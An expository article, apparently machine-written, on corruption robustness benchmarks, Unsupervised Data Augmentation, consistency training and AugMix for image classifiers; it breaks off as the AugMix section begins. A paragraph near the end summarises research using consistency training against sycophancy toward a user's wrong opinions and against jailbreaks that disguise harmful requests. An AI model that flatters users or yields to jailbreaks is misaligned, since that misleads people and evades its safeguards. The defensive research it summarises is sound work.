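# Unsupervised data augmentation and consistency training for robustness to corrupted inputs

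## What corruption robustness is and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "truck". Corruption robustness is how well it keeps giving the right label when noise, blur, fog or heavy compression degrades the photograph without changing what it shows. For example, ResNet-152, a widely used neural network, normally labels a clear photograph of a bird correctly. But Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that when strong random noise is added to the pixels, the network labels nearly every image "bottle", whatever the image shows. They tested three networks and a group of people on twelve kinds of distortion. The people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, yet they did better on nearly all of the distortions. The exceptions were minor colour changes, such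 as conversion to greyscale, where people and networks did about equally well.

Corruption also greatly reduces accuracy on standard tests. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that modern classifiers have an error rate of 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test images and 64% on corrupted copies of them. Clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on the ordinary images, needs to be measured alongside accuracy on the corrupted ones because a training method can raise one and lower the other.

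The formal definition comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Draw a corruption $c$ from a set $C$, apply it to a test image $x$ whose true label is $y$, and ask how often the classifier $f$ is still right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average performance on corrupted inputs. Adversarial robustness, a separate field with a larger literature, concerns the worst small change an attacker could design against a particular classifier. Corruptions such as fog aren't designed to fool a particular classifier, so the average is the natural thing to measure.

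### The corrupted test sets

To measure corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption algorithms to ImageNet's validation images, which serve as its test set. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. The noise corruptions are Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that bit errors can cause. The blur corruptions are defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur from a camera moving quickly, and zoom blur from a camera moving toward the object. The weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital corruptions are contrast changes, elastic transformations that stretch or squeeze small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

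Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. Some of the corruption algorithms are partly random, so no two images get the same fog pattern. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes. Because these images are small, researchers usually use them to try methods that need a lot of compute.

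The assumption that a corruption leaves the right answer unchanged is least secure at severity 5, the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Gaussian noise visibly hurt its test model, CLIP, from severity 3. Other papers report only severity 5, as *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) does for CIFAR. There, a network with no special preparation had 40.8% error on CIFAR-10-C, while four ordinarily trained networks in the AugMix experiments averaged 29.0% error over all five severities. The networks differ, but the choice of severity probably accounts for most of that gap, so it is the first thing to check when comparing two CIFAR-10-C figures.

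### Mean corruption error

Fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average over corruptions mixes hard tests with easy ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for $c$, and the mean corruption error (mCE) over all 15, are

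$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier's error on fog is 30, 40, 55, 75 and 90% at the five severities, and AlexNet's is 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%. The sums are 290 and 400, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 290/400, or 72.5%. Lower is better. This figure is easy to misread as the share of foggy images the classifier got wrong, which is 58% on average. ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, has a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%, which means that its errors on corrupted images come to about three quarters of AlexNet's. The mCE can also exceed 100%, as it does for SqueezeNet, a compact network that scores 104.4%.

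A low mCE can come from two places. The classifier may lose little accuracy under corruption, or it may simply have been better to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate the two with a relative version that first subtracts the clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

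If the invented classifier has 25% clean error and AlexNet 45%, the result for fog is (290 − 125)/(400 − 225), or about 94%. The invented classifier makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog, but fog raises its error by nearly as much. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, which means corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two networks. Relative mCE is only meaningful alongside clean error, because a classifier that is wrong about everything would get a perfect score of zero.

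Model size also affects corruption robustness. Moving from ResNeXt-50 to the larger ResNeXt-101 cut mCE from 68.2% to 62.2% and relative mCE from 88.6% to 80.1%, with no training aimed at robustness. When a paper introduces a new training method and a bigger network together, readers therefore can't credit the whole improvement to the method.

Conventions also vary between papers. Hendrycks and colleagues report plain average error on the CIFAR sets and divide by AlexNet's error only on ImageNet-C. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain and the AlexNet-normalized averages for ImageNet-C. It also warns that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for the test, so small differences between papers may not reflect differences between the models.

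### Keeping test corruptions out of training

The benchmark is meant to estimate how well a classifier handles corruptions it wasn't trained for, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on its 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions, as well as ordinary cropping and mirroring. For tuning, they provide four separate corruptions, one for each family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

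The rule reflects a concern that networks learn little beyond the particular distortion they train on. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on distorted images in 16 broad classes, and each network beat the human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two noises look much alike to a person. Training on more varied images barely helped. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, including one of these noises but not the other, reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

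Results for blur were more mixed. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, measured how often the right label was among a network's top five guesses. Heavy defocus blur cut that figure from 91% to 61%. After brief further training on a mix of sharp and heavily defocused images, the network reached 88% on the blurred images and stayed at 91% on sharp ones. It also improved from 69% to 80% on camera shake, which it had not trained on, but fell slightly on horizontal motion blur, from 83% to 81%. Training with camera shake transferred much better, to both defocus and horizontal motion. When the further training left out sharp images and used only heavy defocus, the network fell to 16% on sharp images.

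Hendrycks and colleagues cite both studies for the claim that networks memorise the corruptions they train on. The noise results strongly support this claim. The blur results fit a weaker claim, that robustness carries over to some similar corruptions but not others, and it is hard to predict which. In both cases, a good score on a corruption used in training is poor evidence of how a network will perform on a new one.

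### Learning from unlabeled images

Another approach is to penalise a network directly for changing its answer when an image is distorted, rather than showing it ever more distortions. This makes it possible to use unlabeled images, which are far cheaper to collect than images that have been labeled with the right answer, usually by a person. Semi-supervised learning trains on both kinds, typically with labels for only 1 to 10% of the examples, according to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020).

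Augmentation means making altered copies of training images, for instance by flipping, cropping or recolouring them. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, write $\hat{x}\sim q(\hat{x}\mid x)$ for an altered copy $\hat{x}$ of an image $x$, and call an augmentation valid if the copy always keeps the true label of the original. In supervised augmentation each copy inherits that label, and training goes on as usual. A consistency loss uses the copy differently. The model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every class for the original and again for the copy, and the loss is a measure $D$ of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

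$$D\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid \hat{x})\big)$$

Common choices for $D$ are the mean squared difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which AugMix uses. Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on a clear image but 0.6 and 0.4 on an altered copy. The mean squared difference, which is calculated without the true label, is 0.09. This penalizes the model for losing confidence even though its top class is the same for both images.

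A consistency loss can't train a classifier alone, because a model can minimize it by giving every image the same probabilities. Semi-supervised methods therefore add a weighted consistency loss to the ordinary loss on labeled images. If images of the same class form clusters, training the model to make the same prediction throughout the neighbourhood of each unlabeled image should push the boundary between classes into the empty space between clusters. But if the model starts out wrong about an image, it can learn to make the same wrong prediction for all the augmented copies.

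*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) used an early form of consistency training to make networks robust to compression, resizing and cropping. It gives the example of two neighbouring video frames that look identical to a person, where a network put the probability of "fox" at 27% in one and 63% in the other. The method penalises differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and for a copy with Gaussian noise. It applies the ordinary loss only to clean images, because using noisy copies as extra training examples made the network fit its task worse. On an image-ranking test, the score of a network trained that way dropped from 7,312 to 5,065 as the noise grew. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) later found that stability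 training protected more consistently than augmentation against distortion types and strengths absent from training. This is some evidence that the consistency loss adds something beyond exposure to altered images.

Other forerunners were designed to need fewer labels. The Π-model (Laine and Aila, 2016, *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*) runs each image through the network twice, with new random alterations each time, and penalises the squared difference between the outputs. Mean Teacher (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017, *Mean teachers are better role models*) takes its targets from a second, teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student network's weights. Virtual adversarial training (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017, *Virtual Adversarial Training*) replaces random noise with the small change that would most alter the model's current prediction.

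Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA) kept this framework but replaced the mild noise with the heavy image changes of RandAugment. This complicates corruption tests, because a model trained with RandAugment's full pool of operations has already trained on images close to a few of the test corruptions. RandAugment draws on the same pool as an older scheme, AutoAugment. Before using that pool in AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, including contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes.

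### What each approach may see

Consistency training competes with methods that can use corrupted images from the deployment environment. Wang and colleagues and *Generalized Semi-Supervised Learning via Self-Supervised Feature Adaptation* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) both compare such settings by the data they allow. The table combines their distinctions and adds supervised augmentation.

| Approach | Labeled images | Unlabeled images during training | Learning at test time | Access to the test corruption |
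|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised augmentation | All training images, plus altered copies | None | None | None, if researchers keep to the benchmark's rule |
| Semi-supervised consistency training | Often few | Many, normally from the same setting as the labeled ones | None | None, unless the unlabeled set happens to contain it |
| Domain adaptation | Many, from the original setting | Many, from the setting of use | None | Yes, without labels, before use |
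| Test-time adaptation | Only for training the source model (the model before adaptation) | None needed | Yes, on the incoming test images | Yes, without labels, during use |

How to interpret a score depends on the last column. A consistency-trained model first sees fog at test time. A model under domain adaptation or test-time adaptation learns from foggy images as part of the method. This is legitimate, but its lower error then measures something different from what the benchmark's training rule was meant to test. Some methods fit more than one setting. Test-time training, for example, adds an extra task during the original training, then keeps learning from that task on the test images.

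The abbreviation UDA has two meanings, which makes these comparisons easier to get wrong. Xie and colleagues use it for Unsupervised Data Augmentation, while Liang and colleagues, like much of the adaptation literature, use it for unsupervised domain adaptation. The CIFAR-10-C results of Wang and colleagues include "UDA-SS", with 16.7% error. This is a domain adaptation method that trains on labeled clean images and unlabeled corrupted ones together, and it is unrelated to RandAugment. Below, UDA always means the method of Xie and colleagues, and domain adaptation is spelled out.

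## Unsupervised Data Augmentation on images and text

Xie and colleagues developed UDA soon after heavier and more varied augmentation raised accuracy in supervised training. They guessed that the augmentations that worked best there would also work best on unlabeled data. The choice of augmentations matters for corruption robustness because it determines which changes a model learns to ignore.

### One training step

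Each training step uses a small batch of labeled examples and a larger batch of unlabeled ones (64 and 448 images for CIFAR-10). A single network processes both, and one update to its weights lowers the sum of two losses.

The labeled batch uses the ordinary supervised loss, the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The labeled images get only weak augmentation, such as crops and flips.

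For each unlabeled image, the network's prediction on a weakly augmented version becomes the target for its prediction on a strongly augmented copy. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x_1\sim p_L}\big[-\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x_1)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_2\sim p_U}\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim q(\hat x\mid x_2)}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(y\mid x_2)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid\hat x)\big)\big]$$

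Here $p_L$ and $p_U$ are the distributions of labeled and unlabeled examples, $y^*$ is the true label of $x_1$, and CE is the cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(p\,\|\,q)=-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$. The weight $\lambda$ on the consistency loss was 1 in most of the experiments, but 20 on ImageNet with a tenth of the labels.

The symbol $\tilde\theta$ stands for a fixed copy of the current weights. Training treats the target as a constant, so no gradient flows through it, and the update pulls the prediction on the altered copy toward the prediction on the original. Otherwise, the network could also lower the loss by becoming less sure about the original. Fixing the target also makes cross-entropy equivalent to the Kullback–Leibler divergence for training, since the two then differ only by a constant. Some later papers describe UDA's loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence for this reason. One of them, *Unsupervised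 Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020), extends the loss to tasks that label every word of a sentence by averaging the divergence over the words.

Early in training, many of the targets are poor. UDA deals with this by applying a confidence mask, which ignores an unlabeled image unless the highest probability in its target exceeds a threshold $\beta$. The threshold was 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 0.5 for ImageNet. UDA also sharpens the targets that pass. It divides the network's raw class scores, $z_y$, by a temperature $\tau$ of 0.4 before turning them into probabilities, which moves more of the probability to the leading class. For a batch $B$ of unlabeled images, the consistency loss becomes

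$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} w(x)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(t(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid\hat x)\big),\qquad t_y(x)=\frac{e^{z_y/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $t(x)$ is the sharpened target, and the mask $w(x)$ is 1 if the highest probability before sharpening exceeds $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are three classes and the network predicts (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) for an unlabeled image. The highest probability is above 0.8, so the image counts. Dividing the scores by 0.4 has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives a target of about (0.994, 0.005, 0.001). If the network predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the augmented copy, the loss is

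$$-0.994\ln 0.5-0.005\ln 0.3-0.001\ln 0.2\approx 0.70$$

The gradient for each class score is the prediction minus the target. For the leading class, that is 0.5 − 0.994, or about −0.49, compared with −0.35 without sharpening. Sharpening therefore pushes the network harder, and toward more confidence on the altered copy than it had on the original, whether the target is right or wrong.

If the first prediction had been (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), the image would have contributed nothing to the consistency loss. Sharpening would have raised 0.75 to about 0.98, but the mask uses the probabilities before sharpening. The formula also divides by the size of the whole batch, including the images that the mask drops. The consistency loss therefore has little influence while the network is unsure of most images, and its influence grows as more of them pass the mask.

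### How UDA alters images and text

For images, UDA uses RandAugment, which draws on 15 operations from a standard Python image library. Some shear, shift or rotate the image. Others change its colours, such as by inverting them, reducing the number of colour levels or adjusting contrast and brightness. Cutout blanks out a patch. For each copy, Xie and colleagues drew two operations at random, each with a random strength, and applied each with probability one half. They did not tune the strengths or the probability. AutoAugment, the older scheme, uses labelled data to search for a good combination of operations. RandAugment skips this search, which suits a method meant for scarce labels.

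The operations overlap with the test corruptions mainly in changing contrast and brightness. At low settings, the sharpness operation also smooths an image slightly, similar to a mild blur. None of the operations adds pixel noise, fog, snow or frost, or compresses the image.

The variety of augmentation operations seems to matter more than any particular one. UDA's error on CIFAR-10 fell gradually as Xie and colleagues let RandAugment draw on more operations. They also describe a trade-off between diversity and validity, because a heavier change is more likely to alter the correct label.

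For text, the main augmentation is back-translation. One model translates an English passage into French and another translates it back, which usually gives a paraphrase. The models choose words partly at random, and a sampling temperature controls how random the choices are. At a temperature of 0 the paraphrases are accurate but identical, while at 1 they are varied but barely readable. Values between 0.7 and 0.9 worked best.

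Back-translation gives little control over which words survive. This is a problem for topic classification, where a few keywords often settle the answer. For DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by topic, the team instead replaced uninformative words at random. It scored each word by TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. If $C$ is the highest score in a text, the probability of replacing word $x_i$ is

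$$\min\!\left(\frac{p\,\big(C-\mathrm{TFIDF}(x_i)\big)}{Z},\,1\right)$$

where $Z$ is the average of $C-\mathrm{TFIDF}(x_i)$ over the text. The most informative word therefore always stays. Dividing by $Z$ makes the average probability equal to $p$ before the cap at 1. The team set $p$ to 0.7, so the method replaces up to about 70% of the words. Replacements come from the whole vocabulary, with a preference for uninformative words, so that a new keyword is unlikely to change the topic.

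### Accuracy on clean images

Xie and colleagues tested their guess about augmentation by training networks on CIFAR-10 with three augmentation schemes. They used each scheme once with all 50,000 labels and ordinary supervised training, and once with 4,000 labels and the consistency loss on unlabeled images. The table gives error on the clean test set.

| Augmentation | Supervised, 50,000 labels | Consistency training, 4,000 labels |
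|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 5.36% | 10.94% |
| Cutout | 4.42% | 5.43% |
| RandAugment | 4.23% | 4.32% |

The augmentations rank the same in both columns, but the choice matters far more in the second. Going from crops and flips to RandAugment removes about a fifth of the supervised error and three fifths of the error under consistency training. With RandAugment, consistency training with 4,000 labels does nearly as well as supervised training with 50,000. On Yelp-5, a collection of reviews with one to five stars, the ranking was also the same with and without consistency training. Xie and colleagues conclude that augmentations that work better in supervised training can "always" help more in semi-supervised training, but three schemes for each of two datasets is limited evidence for such a general claim.

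The comparison with earlier methods also suggests that the augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. The next table again shows error on clean CIFAR-10 images, and all the networks in it have the same architecture. MixMatch, a method from the same year, blends pairs of images.

| Method | 250 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | 53.02% | 31.53% | 17.41% |
| Mean Teacher | 47.32% | 17.32% | 10.36% |
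| Virtual adversarial training | 36.03% | 18.68% | 11.05% |
| MixMatch | 11.08% | 7.75% | 6.24% |
| UDA | 5.43% | 4.75% | 4.32% |

UDA differs from virtual adversarial training in its mask and sharpening as well as its augmentation, so this table alone doesn't show which difference explains UDA's lower error. But consistency training with only crops and flips had 10.94% error at 4,000 labels, almost the same as virtual adversarial training. Most of UDA's advantage over virtual adversarial training at that label count therefore seems to come from RandAugment.

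UDA also needs a lot of unlabeled data. With 4,000 labels, cutting the unlabeled images from 50,000 to 5,000 raised the error from 4.32% to 13.19%. With only 250 labels but all 50,000 unlabeled images, the error was 5.43%. Increasing the network from 1.5 million to 26 million parameters, with the same 4,000 labels, lowered the error to 2.7%.

On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues separated some of these contributions by training ResNet-50 with ordinary augmentation, then with RandAugment on the labeled images, and then with UDA. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct.

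| Training | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 55.09% | 77.28% |
| RandAugment on labeled images | 58.84% | 78.43% |
| UDA | 68.78% | 79.05% |

With a tenth of the labels, RandAugment alone adds 3.75 points, and the consistency loss and unlabeled images together add another 9.94. This experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra images, since the network learns from those images only through the loss. It does show that UDA helps more than supervised augmentation alone when labels are scarce.

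When the team kept every ImageNet label and added 1.3 million unlabeled images from outside the collection, UDA gained only 0.62 points over RandAugment, about half of RandAugment's own gain over ordinary augmentation. The team chose those images by running a classifier trained on ImageNet over a much larger collection and keeping the images with the most confident predictions for each class. This presumably favours clear images over badly degraded ones, because classifiers tend to lose confidence when an object is hard to make out. If so, the added images would have exposed the network to little corruption.

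These gains are all on clean test images. FixMatch, a successor that trains on hard pseudo-labels, beat plain UDA on the benchmarks in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022), but UDA outperformed FixMatch once its confidence better matched its accuracy. Pretraining has also weakened the case for semi-supervised methods in general. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that fine-tuning a large pretrained vision model on a few labeled images per class can match or beat methods that also use many unlabeled images.

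### Accuracy on text

UDA's best-known result is on IMDb, a collection of film reviews that a model must sort into positive and negative. With 20 labeled reviews, UDA had an error rate of 4.20%, compared with 4.32% for the best earlier system without large-scale pretraining, which was trained on 25,000 labeled reviews.

Much of the winning system's accuracy came from BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text and that was trained further on unlabeled film reviews before UDA began. With the same 20 labels but no UDA, this model already had an error of 6.50%. UDA reduced error more when the starting model was weaker, from 18.40% to 5.45% for a smaller BERT model and from 43.27% to 25.23% for a network with random starting weights. On Yelp-5, UDA reduced the error of the most extensively pretrained BERT model only from 32.39% to 32.08%, still well above the 29.32%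 of BERT trained on all 650,000 labels.

With so few labels, a network can memorise the labeled examples long before it learns much from the unlabeled ones. On text, UDA counters this with training signal annealing, which drops a labeled example from the loss when the network already gives its correct class a probability above a limit. The limit rises from chance level to 1 during training. On the slowest schedule, it is only about 27% halfway through training on a five-class task, so the labeled reviews the network learns from are mostly ones it gets wrong.

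Annealing had a large effect on Yelp-5 when the network started from random weights. Error was 50.81% without annealing and 41.35% with the slowest schedule, compared with 50.80% for the same network without UDA. If 50.81% is the score of UDA without annealing, as the description suggests, the consistency loss reduced this network's error only when annealing held back labeled examples.

### How labels spread, in theory

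Xie and Luong (2019), in *Advancing Semi-supervised Learning with Unsupervised Data Augmentation*, explain UDA as a way of spreading label information. The network first learns from the labeled images to classify some unlabeled images correctly. The consistency loss extends those correct predictions to altered copies of the images, which helps the network classify more unlabeled images correctly, and the process repeats.

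Xie and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem. Treat every possible image as a point, and link two points if the augmentation can turn one image into the other. A component is a set of images connected by chains of such links. The theorem makes three assumptions about the augmentation:

- Every altered copy could itself occur in the unlabeled data, which means that $p_U(\hat x)>0$.
- An altered copy always has the same true label as its original.
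- Augmentation is reversible, so if it can turn $x$ into $\hat x$, it can also turn $\hat x$ into $x$.

All the images in a component then share a label, so one labeled example is enough to label all of them. Supervised augmentation passes a label only to the direct neighbours of a labeled image, while UDA can pass it to every image in the component. In a toy example with 15 points and strong augmentation, a supervised method labels 9 points correctly and UDA labels all 15. With weak augmentation, they label 7 and 10 correctly.

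Let $P_i$ be the probability that an example falls in component $i$. With $m$ labeled examples, the method can't infer the label of a new test example if none of the labeled ones fell in its component. The probability of this is

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)^m$$

Suppose there are 10 equally likely components and 20 labels. Each $P_i$ is 0.1, so the probability of failure is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With 20 equally likely components, it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The first case could describe ten classes in which augmentation connects every image of a class to every other. The second could arise if each class split in two, for instance because no augmentation turned a dog seen from the front into a dog seen from the side. Stronger augmentation helps by joining components. In this example, halving the number of components from 20 to 10 reduces the probability of failure about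 as much as doubling the number of labels to 40, which would reduce it to about 13%.

The theorem also includes the claim that a number of labels proportional to $k/\epsilon$, where $k$ is the number of components, is enough for a failure rate of order $\epsilon$. This is true, but the published proof wrongly treats equal components as the worst case. With 20 labels, two equal components give a failure rate of about one in a million, but if one of them contains only 5% of the images, the rate is 1.8%, because the labels often miss the small component. The result still holds because no single term $P_i(1-P_i)^m$ can be larger than $1/(em)$, where $e\approx2.718$, which limits the total to $k/(em)$.

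### Why the theorem doesn't cover unseen corruptions

The formula assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, which is why $P_i$ appears in it twice. Corruption breaks that assumption. If $Q_i$ is the probability that a test image falls in component $i$, the failure rate becomes

$$\sum_i Q_i(1-P_i)^m$$

Suppose every test image has heavy Gaussian noise, and no chain of RandAugment operations leads from a clean photograph to such an image. The noisy images then belong to components that contain no clean images, so $P_i=0$ for each of those components. Since $(1-0)^m=1$ for any $m$, the failure rate is 100% however many clean labels the method has. More clean unlabeled images don't help either, because they add no link to the noisy ones.

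Adding Gaussian noise to the augmentations would create the missing links but break the theorem's other assumptions. The theorem requires augmented images to occur in the unlabeled data, and a collection of clean photographs contains almost no heavily noisy ones. It also requires augmentations to be reversible, but blur and pixelation destroy detail that no augmentation restores. RandAugment already violates this requirement slightly, because it cannot restore the patch that Cutout removes.

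UDA may still work on corrupted images. A real network makes a prediction for every image, and one that has learned to ignore tilts and colour changes may well classify foggy images more accurately. But the theorem gives no reason to expect this, so it has to be tested experimentally.

### Few direct tests on corrupted images

Xie and colleagues' main image experiments use the ordinary test sets of CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, and no corrupted ones. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), which presents Xie's next method, includes results on the corrupted test set ImageNet-C.

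A direct test of UDA's robustness to corruption would compare a network trained with UDA on a few labeled and many unlabeled images against the same network trained with RandAugment but no consistency loss, using CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. The closest ones use a label for every training image, but UDA was designed for training with few labels.

Paul (2021) gives a small example of consistency training in a tutorial for the software library Keras, and names UDA as one of its roots. Paul first trains a teacher network on CIFAR-10 with crops and flips, then trains a student network of the same size on RandAugment copies of the same images. The student's loss is the average of an ordinary supervised loss and a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions on the clean versions. UDA instead uses a single network, whose own predictions serve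 as the targets during training. It also sharpens these targets, while Paul flattens them with a temperature of 10.

The tutorial's short demonstration makes five passes through the data, far too few to judge the method, and ends with clean accuracy of 65.8% for the teacher and 58.5% for the student. Paul also ran full-length experiments and reports that consistency training improved accuracy on both clean images and CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity. This is mildly encouraging for UDA, but the student was trained with RandAugment and the teacher wasn't, so comparing them can't show whether the consistency loss or the augmentation was responsible.

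Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a closer test in *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization*. They used UDA's loss, including the fixed target, and applied two random operations to each image from a list much like RandAugment's. They trained on the labeled CIFAR-10 images and tested on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. All the methods had similar accuracy on clean images, but those with consistency training did better than the ordinary network on corrupted images.

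Xiao and colleagues also tried a version in which a second, small network learns to pick the geometric change that most changes the classifier's prediction. With geometric changes alone, this version beat the full set of random operations on most corruptions. It uses no contrast or brightness changes, so its advantage can't come from training on those test corruptions. Adding random colour changes worked best, and also beat test-time training. But this was Xiao and colleagues' extended method, so the result doesn't show that UDA's own recipe would beat test-time training.

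Results on a different kind of shift raise doubts about how much the consistency loss contributes. PACS is a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and the test is to train on three styles and recognise objects in the fourth. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the consistency loss with an ordinary supervised loss, accuracy was about the same. So with every image labeled, the augmented copies apparently accounted for most of the benefit. In domain adaptation, where the network also had unlabeled images in the new style, a comparison of two rotation-based methods put the consistency loss's contribution at 0.7 to 3.5 points. Neither comparison involved corrupted images, but they suggest that the loss contributes more when it lets a network use images it couldn't otherwise learn from, which fits UDA's results on ImageNet.

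Brown, Schifferer and DiPietro (2021), in *Robust Temporal Ensembling for Learning with Noisy Labels*, used consistency losses to train networks on data with many wrong labels, and also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C. Their method combines a supervised loss that tolerates wrong labels with two consistency losses, one of which takes its targets from an averaged teacher like Mean Teacher's. The average error on CIFAR-10-C was 12.05% with 40% of the training labels wrong and 13.50% with 80% wrong, compared with 26.9% for ordinary training on correct labels.

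The improvement is large, but we can infer little about UDA from it because the network used AugMix for its altered copies, and the figures combine the effects of the augmentation and all three losses. Brown and colleagues also tried RandAugment, which was unsuccessful at extreme levels of label noise. They suggest that it can degrade images too much. UDA may have the same problem because its targets are also sometimes wrong, though its mask removes the least certain of them.

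Some broader comparisons that might have filled the gap omit either UDA or corruption. Liang and colleagues tested eight semi-supervised methods, not including UDA, on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (2024) describes a benchmark for unlabeled data that differs from the labeled data. Its image tests use pictures converted to greyscale or drawn from different collections, not the 15 standard corruptions.

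*Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) tests UDA with unlabeled images from classes missing from the labeled set. On CIFAR-100 with 1,000 labels, UDA's accuracy stayed between 38% and 40% as the share of such images grew, while FixMatch fell from 44% to 18%. A network trained on the labels alone scored 42%, so UDA slightly reduced clean accuracy here. These results don't show how UDA handles corruption, because a corrupted image of a known class still has a correct label among the known classes, while an image from an unseen class does not.

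### Consistency training of language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used the same idea to make language models less susceptible to misleading cues in a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, cite UDA as a precursor. They trained models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing a user's wrong opinion as they would without it, and did the same for jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's refusal. One version matches the model's written answers and another matches its internal activations. Both made the models less likely to agree with a wrong opinion, and matching answers did so without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) likewise trains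 a model to refuse a disguised harmful request as it would refuse the plain one. Unlike fog in a picture, which carries no information about whether the picture shows a dog, a user's suggestion is sometimes right, so a model can lose useful information by ignoring it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four such methods and found that correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training also transferred poorly to suggestions in new positions in the prompt. In one comparison, matching activations removed 82% of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions placed before the answer options, as in training, but only 17% when they came after the options.

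## AugMix and the cost of robustness on clean images

AugMix is a better test than UDA of how a consistency loss affects robustness to corruption. Removing UDA's consistency loss also removes its unlabeled images from training. Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix's loss only to labeled images, so a network trained without it still learns from every image. They also tested on corrupted images and reported accuracy on clean ones.

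### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix uses nine simple operations from AutoAugment's pool. Five rotate, shear or shift the image, and the other four change its colours. One of these four, solarizing, inverts the brightest pixels.

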